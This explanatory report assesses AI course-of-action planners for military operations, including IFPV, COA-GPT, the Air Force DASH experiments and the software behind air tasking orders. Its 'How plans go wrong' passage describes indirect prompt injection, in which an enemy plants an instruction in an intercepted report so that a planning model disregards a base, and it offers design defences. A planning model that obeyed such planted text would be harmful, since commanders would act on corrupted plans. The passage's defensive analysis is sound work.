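*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhengzhou University in China, tested a planner of this kind on simulated air strikes. The system has four parts. Pathfinder looks for routes that avoid air defences. Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time. Planner writes timed actions for every bomber and fighter. Validator, a set of fixed rules, checks the plan and returns any violations to Planner, which repairs the plan and resubmits it.

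The full system succeeded in 86 percent of runs, against 72 percent for a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. It lost an average of 1.33 aircraft per run, and the single model lost 2.28. The paper reports no test of the single model with Validator attached, so some of the gain may come from the rule checks rather than the specialised agents. Without Pathfinder, the system's success rate fell to 65 percent, below that of the single model. The paper's settings specify 100 runs, so this difference could be chance, but the result provides no evidence that dividing the work helps by itself.

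These runs used a fairly simple opponent. In a separate test, the opponent used a model to predict the attackers' movements and react to them. The full system succeeded in 61 percent of those runs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working alone, in 49 percent. The simulator is also crude, with a flat map and fights that last at most 20 seconds of simulated time. The results are modest evidence for the design, and they concern single air strikes, which are much simpler than campaigns.

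Huang and colleagues score each plan by its success rate, minus penalties for losses, ammunition use and drift from the planned route. Someone has to choose the weights, as in the staff's comparison of convoys, and here they do so before the commander sees a ranking.

A language model that ranked the seven plans from their text alone picked the same best and worst plans as the simulation. But it put one plan fourth that came sixth in simulation, where the opponent's fire caught the aircraft on a route that had looked reasonable in text. Human experts came closer to the simulated order. So a language model may be good enough to discard the weakest drafts, but it can't replace a simulation. Even this result needs some caution, because the paper's tables are hard to reconcile. The plan numbered 7 comes last in the simulated ranking, while another table lists a Plan 7, possibly a different one,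 with the highest success rate of seven.

### COA-GPT

COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the planner with the fullest public documentation. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the complete prompt given to the model. The original version used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long overtaken, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a commander's assistant and gave it short extracts from doctrine, such as a list of the forms of manoeuvre. The user supplied the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and coordinates. Some tests also included a map image. The model then had to produce a named plan, a short account of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. Each command was either to move to a point and fight anything on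 the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit.

The prompt also asked the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. These are four of the five tests that a staff applies to a course of action. The fifth, completeness, is roughly covered by the rule that every unit needs a command. But the model only had to argue that a plan was feasible, without calculating whether it was. COA-GPT had no separate fuel or timing check, so only simulation would reveal a bad plan.

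An officer saw each plan as arrows on a map with a summary. The officer could type in changes, and the model then wrote a new version. Once the officer approved a plan, the software simulated it several times and reported the results.

The researchers ran these simulations in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with its units altered to resemble military ones. In their scenario, Operation TigerClaw, 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, which mostly stayed in fixed positions at the crossings.

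Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times. The researchers compared the scores with those of a human expert, who played 15 games, and with published results for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Even without human feedback, COA-GPT's text-only version beat all the reinforcement learning programs on average. It wrote a plan in seconds, while one of the reinforcement learning programs had needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles. Human feedback raised the scores further, and the best version scored 3.4 percent below the human expert.

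COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because it gave each unit a single command at the start, whereas the expert and the learning programs could adjust throughout the fight. A plan with heavy losses could still score well because it earned 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and 10 for each unit that crossed a bridge, minus 10 for each friendly unit lost. Few commanders would accept losing one unit for each enemy unit destroyed, but that exchange left the score unchanged.

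The human feedback wasn't typical of a headquarters either. The researchers gave the model the same two instructions for every plan. The second named the bridge that the scout should hold and told it to split most of the other units into two groups and send them towards the enemy's artillery. This instruction supplied a large part of the battle plan, so some of the improvement came from a person who already had a good idea of what to do.

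By July 2026 COA-GPT had become a testbed for studying how soldiers and AI plan together. The Army took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, which it calls its largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a new interface in which leaders at several levels of command draw on a shared map to show the agents what they want. A line on a map can show a boundary more exactly than a paragraph can. Researchers can also swap components without rebuilding the system. The Army says the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its account came out midway through the experiment and contains no performance results.

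### The Transformational Model

Generating courses of action is only part of planning, and according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), little research has looked at how to fit AI into the planning processes that doctrine prescribes. The US Air Force instead began by listing the decisions that people make. Its Transformational Model, developed by Colonel Jonathan Zall in 2022, divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each describing one choice and the information it requires. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the subfunctions fall into four areas called battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management.

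Generating courses of action is one of 13 subfunctions of battle management. AFCEA's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort* lists others, including parsing orders and plans, searching an area and applying priorities. The subfunction "perceive actionable entity" means working out which actions on an object are possible, permissible and desirable (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The object may be an enemy launcher to attack or a friendly ship to resupply. "Match effectors" then finds the best weapon for a target, and the result feeds into "generate battle courses of action", which sets out the steps of the operation.

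The Air Force hopes to build a small program for each subfunction. This makes testing easier, because testers can see which step failed. It also lets a company write a tool for one decision without understanding the rest, and helps show what kind of software each decision needs. As with the tests for a course of action, software can calculate whether an action is possible, and the commander judges whether it is desirable. Whether it is permissible may depend on a paragraph in the rules of engagement, which a language model can find and quote.

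The 13 steps deal with problems that come up during a fight, such as a new target, and together they don't make a campaign plan. Planning has its own list of 12 subfunctions, which the Air Force worked on with the Navy, according to the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024).

### How errors add up over 13 steps

A tool that does one step well may still be part of an unreliable process. In the Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense describes, the best tool produced courses of action that were viable 97 percent of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that software did all 13 steps, that each was right 97 percent of the time and that errors were independent, so that a mistake in one step made a mistake in another no more or less likely. The chance that all 13 were right would be

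0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

About one plan in three would therefore contain at least one error.

Real errors are not independent. Some problems are harder at every step because the weapons are unfamiliar or the reports contradict each other. If the software makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten but gets each step right only 70 percent of the time on the tenth, its average accuracy per step is still 97 percent. It would get all 13 steps right in about 90 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent if errors were independent. But on the hard problems it would get all 13 right only 1 percent of the time, and these are probably the cases where a commander most wants help.

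Errors also spread from one step to the next. Richard and colleagues note that each step's output becomes the next step's input, so a small early difference can change the whole plan. They infer this from how agents work and from research outside the military, and did no experiments of their own. Spreading errors make bad plans worse, but they don't by themselves lower the 67 percent, which already counts a plan as wrong after its first error. If the first step puts the convoy in the wrong place, the later steps may work out routes, fuel and patrol times correctly, but for the wrong location.

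Checks can greatly improve the odds that all 13 steps are right. If a check after each step found and fixed 80 percent of the errors, each step would be right 99.4 percent of the time and all 13 would be right about 92 percent of the time, again assuming independent errors. But suppose half the errors come from wrong figures in a database that the checking program also uses. The check would miss those and fix only 40 percent of all errors, and the chance that all 13 steps are right would drop to 79 percent. Comparing a figure with a second source, such as a phone call to the base, helps more than running another program on the same data.

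### How plans go wrong

A missing constraint is the most awkward failure because the plan can still pass every check. Suppose the country that owns the East base allows emergency landings but not combat missions. The agreement is in a diplomatic message, but nobody has entered it in the table of bases. The solver would approve the plan to fly the first patrol from East, and staff might discover the mistake only when the host government refused to let the fighters take off. A language model with access to the message might catch this, which is a good reason to use one, but it would have to search for the rule without being told to.

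Stale data cause a simpler kind of failure. If four other aircraft from the closed base land at North at 10:05 but the parking table updates only once an hour, the plan sends fighters to spaces that are no longer free. An agent's memory can make this worse. Richard and colleagues describe a system that passes both observations and its own inferences from one shift to the next without marking which is which. An agent might infer from an hour without take-offs that South's runway is damaged. The next shift would find "South: runway damaged" in the record and might treat it as a report from the base.

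Language models also invent facts, often when data is missing. If the entry for missiles at East is blank, a model may write that East has them because most bases of that kind do. A good defence is software that links every figure to a database entry and rejects any figure without one. This won't catch a false entry, but it stops the model from supplying its own numbers.

Inputs can also be wrong before the agent reads them. If the fuel figure of 2,400 is in pounds and the software reads it as kilograms, the fighters can actually fly only about 160 km and can't reach any of the three bases. A format check would pass the figure because it looks normal. The sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich included in COA-GPT's prompt contains a similar error, in which the command for an aviation unit carries the identification number of a mechanised infantry unit. A one-line rule that compares the number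 in the command with the aviation unit's own number would catch it.

An enemy can corrupt inputs on purpose. A language model receives both instructions and data as text and can confuse the two, so it might follow an instruction to disregard East that was planted in an intercepted report. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and Richard and colleagues warn that checks on format and range don't show that retrieved text is safe. Designers can limit the damage by keeping the solver's constraints in files that the language model can't change, so that planted text can't raise the fuel limit. But if the enemy changes the number of parking spaces at North in the database, the solver will use the false number.

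## Do machine-made plans hold up when they are tested?

The best-known evidence that software can out-plan people comes from the US Air Force, which in 2025 began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, programmers from several companies and the Air Force spend about two weeks in Las Vegas working on tools for particular decisions in the service's 13-step model of battle management. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, try the tools in a simulated battle. The tools were much faster than people in all three 2025 experiments. It is harder to tell whether their plans were better, because most of the figures come from Air Force press releases.

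| Experiment | Task for the software | Software teams | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions on an object are possible, permissible and desirable | 4 companies, 1 military | US and Canadian |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Find the best weapon for a target | 6 companies, 1 military | US |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write a full course of action | 6 companies, 1 military | US, Canadian and British |
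| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military | US Air Force and Space Force |

### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In DASH-1, battle managers first fought a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The problems ranged from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly planes, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved, reports from an "initial analysis" that crews' average decision time fell sevenfold with the software, which responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel who led the project said the software's errors were "on par with human error".

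Every crew did the run without software first, so by the second run they had practised. Practice could explain part of the sevenfold difference, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. The Air Force could have avoided this problem by having half the crews start with the software. The claim about errors is also ambiguous. If it means that the error rate stayed the same, three times as many valid solutions come with three times as many wrong ones. At 80 percent accuracy, a crew that proposes 10 actions makes two mistakes and software that proposes 30 makes six.

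The results of DASH-2 were more mixed. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the project for the Space Force, said that staff made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in "roughly eight seconds". He added that not all of the software's plans were completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. An officer could easily miss this error, because the weapon suits the target on a clear day. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks.

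The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and doesn't mention plans that failed. Both accounts can be true, since people may have made just as many mistakes. Henley also reports that a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, which means one flaw caused about two-thirds of that tool's errors. A programmer can fix such a flaw permanently, but until someone finds it, the tool will repeat the same error in every plan the flaw affects. Human mistakes are probably more varied, which gives colleagues a better chance of noticing them.

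Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review them all. The tools ranked their options, though, so officers would look mainly at the first few. The Air Force hasn't released figures on how often the top-ranked option was valid, which would be more useful to know than the total number of options.

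The speed figures don't agree either. A drop from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement, or 400-fold per plan. Col. John Ohlund, by then the project's leader, put the improvement at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). One battle manager told the same reporter that the process took about ten minutes without the software. These people may have been timing different things. The eight seconds seem to cover only the software's calculation, while a headquarters would care how long it takes for an officer to choose an option and be willing to defend it.

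DefenseScoop's article is the closest thing to an outside account of DASH-2, because its reporter watched part of it. One captain said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The companies' programmers often sat beside the battle managers and improved their software between 45-minute practice runs. This is a sensible way to develop software, but the final runs therefore tested the tools on a kind of scenario their makers already knew well.

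### The 97 percent result

The most quoted figures come from DASH-3. Operators and software had to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools wrote courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

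This compares the best of several tools with typical people. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores or the score of the best human crew. The top tool's score may also partly reflect luck. If judges scored 20 independent plans from each of seven equally good tools, and each plan had an 80 percent chance of being viable, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one tool scored 95 percent or higher. Luck would matter much less with hundreds of plans per tool, but the release doesn't give the number of plans.

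The human score of 48 percent is surprisingly low for trained military personnel, and Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for it. The organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour under pressure to solve problems that involved several services. Most of the operators knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They couldn't rely on the performance figures they knew, because the real data are classified and everyone worked with unclassified approximations. Under stress, they also forgot or misremembered parts of a briefing they had been given to read beforehand.

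The software and the human crews received the same briefing, so the test was fair in that respect. But the company behind the best tool tidied the data for its software before the run, and the published time of under a minute apparently excludes this work. In a real headquarters the data change every day, so someone would have to repeat the preparation or automate it. The human crews might also have done better with tidier spreadsheets.

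DASH-3 also gives little evidence of whether the companies had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes weather data as a key focus of the experiment, but Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather. The organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that a storm had closed an airfield. This tests whether a crew can work around the closure, but not whether software will notice from a forecast that cloud makes an infrared weapon useless.

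Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners by itself. The result is decent evidence that well-prepared software can apply a long list of ranges, fuel limits and success rates more reliably than people who have just seen the list. That would be valuable in a war, when staffs will face unfamiliar problems. The result is much weaker evidence that software would beat an experienced staff working on its own network with data it knows.

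The DASH-3 figures compare plans made by people with plans made by software, so they also leave out the most likely arrangement, in which an officer works with the tool. Officers who started from the software's draft might do better than either people or software alone, because they would spot the unrealistic parts. They might also do worse than the software if they changed good plans for mistaken reasons.

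### What counts as a viable plan?

The Air Force hasn't published its scoring rules for DASH-3, and "viable and tactically valid" could mean several things. The best clue comes from a forerunner in September 2024, in which eight companies and a military team worked on the same task. According to Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*, members of the Air Force team that hosted the event considered each tool's speed, correctness, completeness and ease of use. The host team's leader said that software should not ignore good options that are "physically possible and tactically sound". If the DASH-3 judges used a similar standard, a viable plan is one that could be carried out and that a competent officer would find reasonable.

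Viability covers only part of what a staff asks of a course of action. It includes feasibility and probably suitability, but it needn't include whether the losses are acceptable or whether the plans differ in substance. Ten viable plans might all send the same bomber along the same route and differ only in the tanker. A pass-or-fail score also can't show which of two viable plans is better. An officer who writes one excellent plan and one that fails scores 50 percent, while software that writes two mediocre but viable plans scores 100 percent.

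Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began the experiment as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her remark is compatible with a viability score of 97 percent, but it suggests that officers still had a fair amount of work to do to turn viable plans into finished ones.

It is also unclear who judged the plans. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated them. The team that leads the experiments also wrote the 13-step model behind them and helped choose the companies, so it has an interest in good results. The 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, was a partner in all three 2025 experiments and collected data on the operators in DASH-2, which is some protection against overly generous scoring. But no full report appears to be public, and the press releases don't include the number of operators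 or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Ohlund's statement that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3 has the same weakness, because it depends on how closely the team looked.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tasks from the first three experiments in a single experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each simulation linked three tools built by different teams, so that the output of one became the input of the next. MASH could therefore provide the first real evidence on how errors build up across steps.

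So far the Air Force has shown that the tools can exchange data, but not how often the final plans were viable. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Capt. Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier but could complete five or six with the software. That is a large gain, but it is one captain's account, and his team had also had a week of practice. The researcher who led the event for the Air Force's laboratory saw a "remarkable increase" in the quality of the plans in the second week. By then the programmers had changed the tools to suit the airmen and Space Force personnel evaluating them. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data analysis was still "ongoing", although early trends resembled the previous results.

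The Air Force described another DASH in September 2026, and its design was better in some ways. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software measured the runs in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. The organisers also changed the rules of engagement in the middle of a run, which is a good test because a tool that still uses the old rules will keep recommending strikes that are no longer allowed. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory and problems with no perfect answer. Henley's article gives no figures for speed or viability, so the more demanding experiments of 2026 have yet to confirm the results of 2025.

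### Tests outside the Air Force

Independent research gives more detail about methods but less about real staffs. Most of it tests plans in simulation, where results depend heavily on how the opponent behaves. Huang and colleagues' air-strike planner, for example, succeeded much less often against an opponent that predicted its moves.

*AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) examines the same problem across 150 invented scenarios, including a naval interdiction, an attack on air defences and a humanitarian evacuation. The researchers fixed the blue side's first plan and let the red side respond to it. Blue's average advantage score fell from 0.518 when red had only one response to 0.486 when red could choose the best of eight. The quality of red's response rose from 0.163 with one option to 0.265 with four and 0.313 with sixteen, so most of the gain came from the first few alternatives. This suggests that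 an enemy wouldn't need enormous computing power to find a better response to a fixed plan. Because the scenarios are invented, the scores can't be read as chances of winning a battle.

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) studies ground combat that is already under way. Its software searches for better starting positions and simulates the results, and the paper concludes that this can be fast enough to help a commander in some situations. It leaves open how to group the results so that a commander can understand them and how the commander and the software should interact, which a headquarters would need to know before relying on the system.

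Researchers are also starting to build common tests for language models, such as *MA-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark for operational planning. Benchmarks make it easier to compare models, but they can't replace a trial with officers. COA-GPT's researchers compared their software with only one person, an expert at a strategy game. No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared real staffs that had a planning tool with similar staffs that didn't.

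### What would a convincing test need?

A better test could have each crew solve half the problems with the tool and half without it, in random order, so that the effects of practice and differences in talent roughly cancel out. When crews work without the tool, they should get the same tidied data, since otherwise the software would get credit for the work of whoever tidied the spreadsheets. The test should also score the software alone, to show what the officers add. The crews should include both experienced planners working in their own field and people from outside it.

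The judges shouldn't know who or what wrote each plan. Software tends to write in a recognisable format, so someone would have to put every plan into the same template. At least two judges from outside the programme should score each plan separately, and the organisers should publish how often they agreed, because a score of 97 percent means little if experienced officers can't agree on which plans are viable.

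The test would also need about 75 independent plans from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true viability rates of 48 and 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference between 90 and 97 percent would take about 190 from each group. Plans for the same problem tend to share the same mistakes, so 300 answers to one problem provide far less evidence than one answer to each of 300 problems.

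The opponent should be a team of officers who see what the blue side does and try to defeat it. The judges would then score both the plan on paper and the outcome of the fight, including losses and the fuel and missiles left for the next day. A tool that always picks the most efficient route may be easy to ambush by the third day, and this test would reveal that weakness where a viability score would not show it.

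Finally, the organisers should damage the data, as happens in war. They could delete a fifth of the fuel entries, delay ship positions by an hour or add two contradictory reports about a runway. A good plan would then have to flag what is missing, so judges should penalise a confident plan based on an invented figure more heavily than a request for information. The Air Force already has the site, the operators and the software to time each run, so it could do much of this in a future DASH. It would also have to publish the scores of all the tools, including those that did badly.

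## How close is the air tasking order to being written and issued by software?

In the DASH experiments, software worked on one problem at a time, such as an airstrike or a damaged base. An Air Operations Center has to solve hundreds of such problems every day and fit the answers together in the air tasking order. Software has long turned the finished plan into the text of that order. People still do most of the work of choosing what goes into it, and there is no public evidence that any air force has let an AI system issue the order by itself.

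### The six stages of the cycle

One entry in the order might tell a squadron to send four fighters, each with two guided bombs, to a radar site at 14:10 and to refuel from a particular tanker on the way home. Other entries cover the tankers, escorts and surveillance drones. The overall commander normally delegates joint air targeting to the commander of the air component, according to The Lightning Press's *Joint Air Operations Planning*, a summary of US doctrine. The order should include the targets for every service's aircraft, so that two units don't attack the same site or get in each other's way.

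The air tasking cycle has six stages, which closely match the phases of targeting. Suppose the headquarters in the Taiwan blockade scenario is preparing Thursday's missions:

1. Objectives: the air commander decides how to divide the effort, for example half the flights to protect convoys, a third to attack missile batteries and the rest in reserve.
2. Target development: intelligence staff and the other services propose targets. The staff merges the lists, removes sites that forces may not attack and ranks what remains.
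3. Weapon and aircraft matching: planners calculate which weapons each target needs, then assign aircraft, escorts, tankers and times. The result is the master air attack plan.
4. Order production: the staff converts this plan into the air tasking order, adds instructions on airspace and procedures, and sends everything to the units.
5. Execution: squadrons plan their routes, load weapons and fly, while the centre follows the missions and changes them where necessary.
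6. Assessment: analysts judge what the attacks achieved, and their conclusions shape the objectives of a later order.

### Why the cycle takes about 72 hours

An air tasking order normally covers 24 hours, and detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before that period starts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*. The staff needs this time to assess progress, anticipate the enemy, adjust the strategy and include what the other services want. The length is a convention that commanders can change to suit the theatre.

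The staff starts planning a new order every day, so it works on several at once. At noon on Thursday, crews are flying Thursday's order while planners prepare the orders for Friday, Saturday and Sunday. The last missions in an order take off almost 96 hours after planning for it began, so some of the assumptions behind them may be four days old.

Writing the order takes only a small part of the 72-hour cycle. Suppose setting objectives takes 12 hours, target development 24, matching 12 and order production 8, and the squadrons need 16 hours to prepare. If software cut matching and production from 20 hours to one, the cycle would still take 53 hours. A bigger reduction would require faster decisions about targets or less time for the squadrons, which have to brief crews and load weapons.

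### How urgent targets fit in

A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel at noon may be gone by 12:30. Planners prepare for this by leaving some aircraft in the air tasking order without an assigned target, either in the air or ready on the ground. When the launcher appears, duty officers choose one of these aircraft or divert one from a less important target. They check its weapons, its fuel and the airspace on the way, get approval for the strike and send the crew the change.

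An air force can hit some targets within minutes by diverting nearby aircraft, even though its planning cycle takes three days. But this depends on choices planners made earlier. If no nearby aircraft carries a suitable weapon, faster software won't help much. A diverted aircraft also leaves its original target untouched, so planners may have to put that target on a later order.

The Air Force has concentrated many of its AI experiments on dynamic targeting, the handling of urgent targets. Its experimental operations centre at Nellis in Nevada closed its 2025 series with Capstone 2025, which covered AI for command and control, dynamic targeting and work with allies, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. Urgent targets suit AI tools because each one is a single problem and a person already has to approve the strike.

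### An old system and a failed replacement

The Air Force fielded the Theater Battle Management Core System in 2000 and used it for many years to produce the air tasking order. GovCIO Media's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run’s New Software* describes the system as hard to use, but US and allied air forces came to depend on it. Janes calls it the technical backbone for planning and executing their air tasking orders. It is part of a collection of programs that the Air Force calls Increment 10.1 of the Air Operations Center.

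By 2009 the Air Force was working on AOC 10.2, a replacement for the whole collection. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2017) wrote that it was necessary because Increment 10.1's applications were increasingly difficult to combine, and this and the system's security weaknesses would eventually make it impossible to sustain. AOC 10.2 was supposed to make it easier to update one application without disturbing the others.

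Northrop Grumman won the $374 million development contract in 2013. The estimate later rose to $745 million, and the system's total lifetime cost, including purchase and support, rose to more than $3.5 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2016 officials had to declare a "Critical Change", a formal notice of serious delay and cost growth. The Air Force ordered work to stop in April 2017, after lawmakers declined to move more money to the project. It ended the contract that July, when the project was more than three years late, according to Defense News' *Air Force cancels Air Operations Center 10.2 contract, starts new Pathfinder effort* (2017).

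Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Air Force had spent over half a billion dollars in ten years without getting "any meaningful capability", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Air Force Cancels Air Weapons System After Sinking More Than $500 Million*. In a later budget document, *Air & Space Ops Center 10.2 RDT&E*, the Air Force blamed slow acquisition methods that delivered nothing for years. That explanation is plausible, but changing the method doesn't make dozens of old applications easier to connect. An AI planner would need those connections too, to get data on aircraft, weapons and targets.

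### Kessel Run and the tanker problem

The Air Force announced AOC Pathfinder, in which programmers would work directly with the people who use the software, on the day it cancelled AOC 10.2. The Air Force expected to deliver modern tools within a year of starting, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *Airmen given direct access to AOC development process*. The work went to Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in-house and has also maintained the old system since 2017.

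Jigsaw, one of Kessel Run's tools, helps planners assign tankers. Planners at the centre in Qatar that runs air operations in the Middle East previously worked out the refuelling on a whiteboard, which is difficult. Suppose four groups of fighters need 15, 15, 20 and 25 tonnes of fuel, in that order, and each tanker can supply 40. If a planner fills the tankers in order, the first two groups use one tanker and the third uses another. Neither tanker has enough left for the fourth group, so a third is needed. Pairing one 15-tonne group with the 25-tonne group and the other with the 20-tonne group takes only two tankers.

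This is easy to see with four groups, but with 30 groups and ten tankers there are 10³⁰ possible assignments, before considering times and routes. Optimisation software can rule out large numbers of bad combinations at once, so it doesn't have to try them all. Even a program that only adds up the fuel as a planner reassigns groups will catch mistakes, and it also helps when a tanker breaks down and somebody has to revise the plan quickly.

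Kessel Run combined Jigsaw with other programs, including Slapshot, a tool for building the master air attack plan, in the Kessel Run All-Domain Operations Suite, or KRADOS. Katz and Ising (2021), who worked at Kessel Run, write that the Qatar centre asked for the suite in November 2020 because the old system kept causing problems. The centre wanted to try it "even if we expect some initial pain", and Kessel Run set it up there the next month.

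In May 2021 the centre became the first to use KRADOS for real operations, according to Volpe, a public affairs officer for AFCENT, the Air Force's Middle East command. Its nine applications still ran beside the old Theater Battle Management Core System. AFCENT announced that the centre switched over on 20 November 2022 and produced the first air tasking and airspace orders built and flown without the old system. Pathfinder had promised modern tools within a year, but moving one centre off the old system took more than five years.

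### What the centres used in 2026

The old system, Increment 10.1, is no longer in daily use in at least the Qatar centre, but as far as the public record shows, the Air Force has not retired it across the force. It was still the standard software in March 2026, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force has 21 Air Operations Centers and that KRADOS has started to reach others besides Qatar. Neither source lists the centres that have it.

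| Software | Purpose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increment 10.1 | Plans and controls air operations | Standard at the centres, with regular upgrades |
| C2Core Air | Performs many of a centre's core functions | Interim suite, with deployment to all centres planned for fiscal 2026 |
| KRADOS | Connects planning applications and their data | Qatar's daily system since 2022, reaching other centres |
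| AppTX | Moves existing applications to cloud computing | Still in development |
| Next-generation programme | Adds AI, combined data and better security | Contract planned for June 2027 |

The Air Force plans to use C2Core Air, a software suite from the contractor Parsons, until KRADOS and AppTX, which together make up an upgrade called Block 20, are ready. This stopgap is a sign that KRADOS is late. In June 2026 Parsons (2026) announced a $99 million order that includes five more years of support for C2Core Air, "with deployments across all Air Operations Centers". That wording could mean that every centre already had the software or that the order would pay to install it. In March DOT&E still described deployment to all centres as a plan.

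Even upgrades to the old software have been difficult. The Air Force took from October 2024 to April 2025 to test one, partly because it was so complex to install. It judged the upgrade effective with limitations but not suitable. Suitability covers matters such as reliability and training. The next upgrade passed on both measures in May 2025.

KRADOS had not had an operational test by March 2026. Testers observed two usability trials of Block 20 and saw a combatant command use it in a major exercise, but these did not count as operational tests, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 assessment, *Air Operations Center*. The Air Force later postponed the first operational test from late 2025 to early 2026 because the system was not mature enough. In its annual reports since fiscal 2022, DOT&E has also asked for a schedule showing when Block 20's functions will be ready to test, and for data on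 how reliably the centre's software runs.

A centre can run on KRADOS every day while the Air Force considers the suite too immature to test, probably because the Air Force wants software that can support a centre in any kind of conflict, including a major war. A suite could handle the routine flights of late 2022 and still fail with several times as many missions, damaged networks and a dozen allies. Years of daily use in Qatar are good evidence that the software can produce an order, but much weaker evidence of how it would cope with a war over Taiwan.

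AI's role is modest so far. In February 2026 Kessel Run announced the next-generation programme, which is to use AI "to accelerate decision-making", but it will not choose a supplier until 2027. The current $374 million support contract with SAIC ends that summer, which leaves little room for delay. In September 2026, *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker 2026) reported that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions.

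### Which stages could software take over?

Several stages contain both a calculation and a decision, so the prospects differ within a stage as well as between stages.

| Stage | What software can calculate | What people have to decide or agree | AI support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Flights and weapons available for each objective | What matters most and which risks to accept | Language models can draft and summarise |
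| Target development | Duplicates, locations and conflicts with lists of protected sites | Whether to attack, and in what order | Maven helps find and manage targets |
| Matching | Weapons, aircraft, tankers and times | Target values, acceptable losses and allied limits | Maven proposes weapons for single targets, and larger tools are experimental |
| Order production | Entries in the required format | Release of the order | Conventional software is enough |
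| Execution | Available aircraft and the effects of a change | Approval of new targets and diversions | Experimental tools suggest options |
| Assessment | Visible damage and weapons used | Whether the attacks advanced the objective | Software can help analyse images |

Matching weapons to targets is the best candidate for automation. If one bomb has a 60 percent chance of destroying a target, two have a chance of 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent and three have 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 percent, provided the bombs succeed or fail independently. A staff that wants at least a 90 percent chance against each of 20 targets therefore needs 60 bombs. If it has only 50, software can show that giving three bombs to ten targets and two to the other ten would destroy about 18 targets on average. It can also check whether enough aircraft and tankers are available to deliver the bombs.

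Someone has to give each target a value before the software can choose which ten get the third bomb, just as the staff has to weight its criteria when it compares courses of action. These values come from the commander's objectives, so assigning them is hard to automate, even though the output may be only a few numbers.

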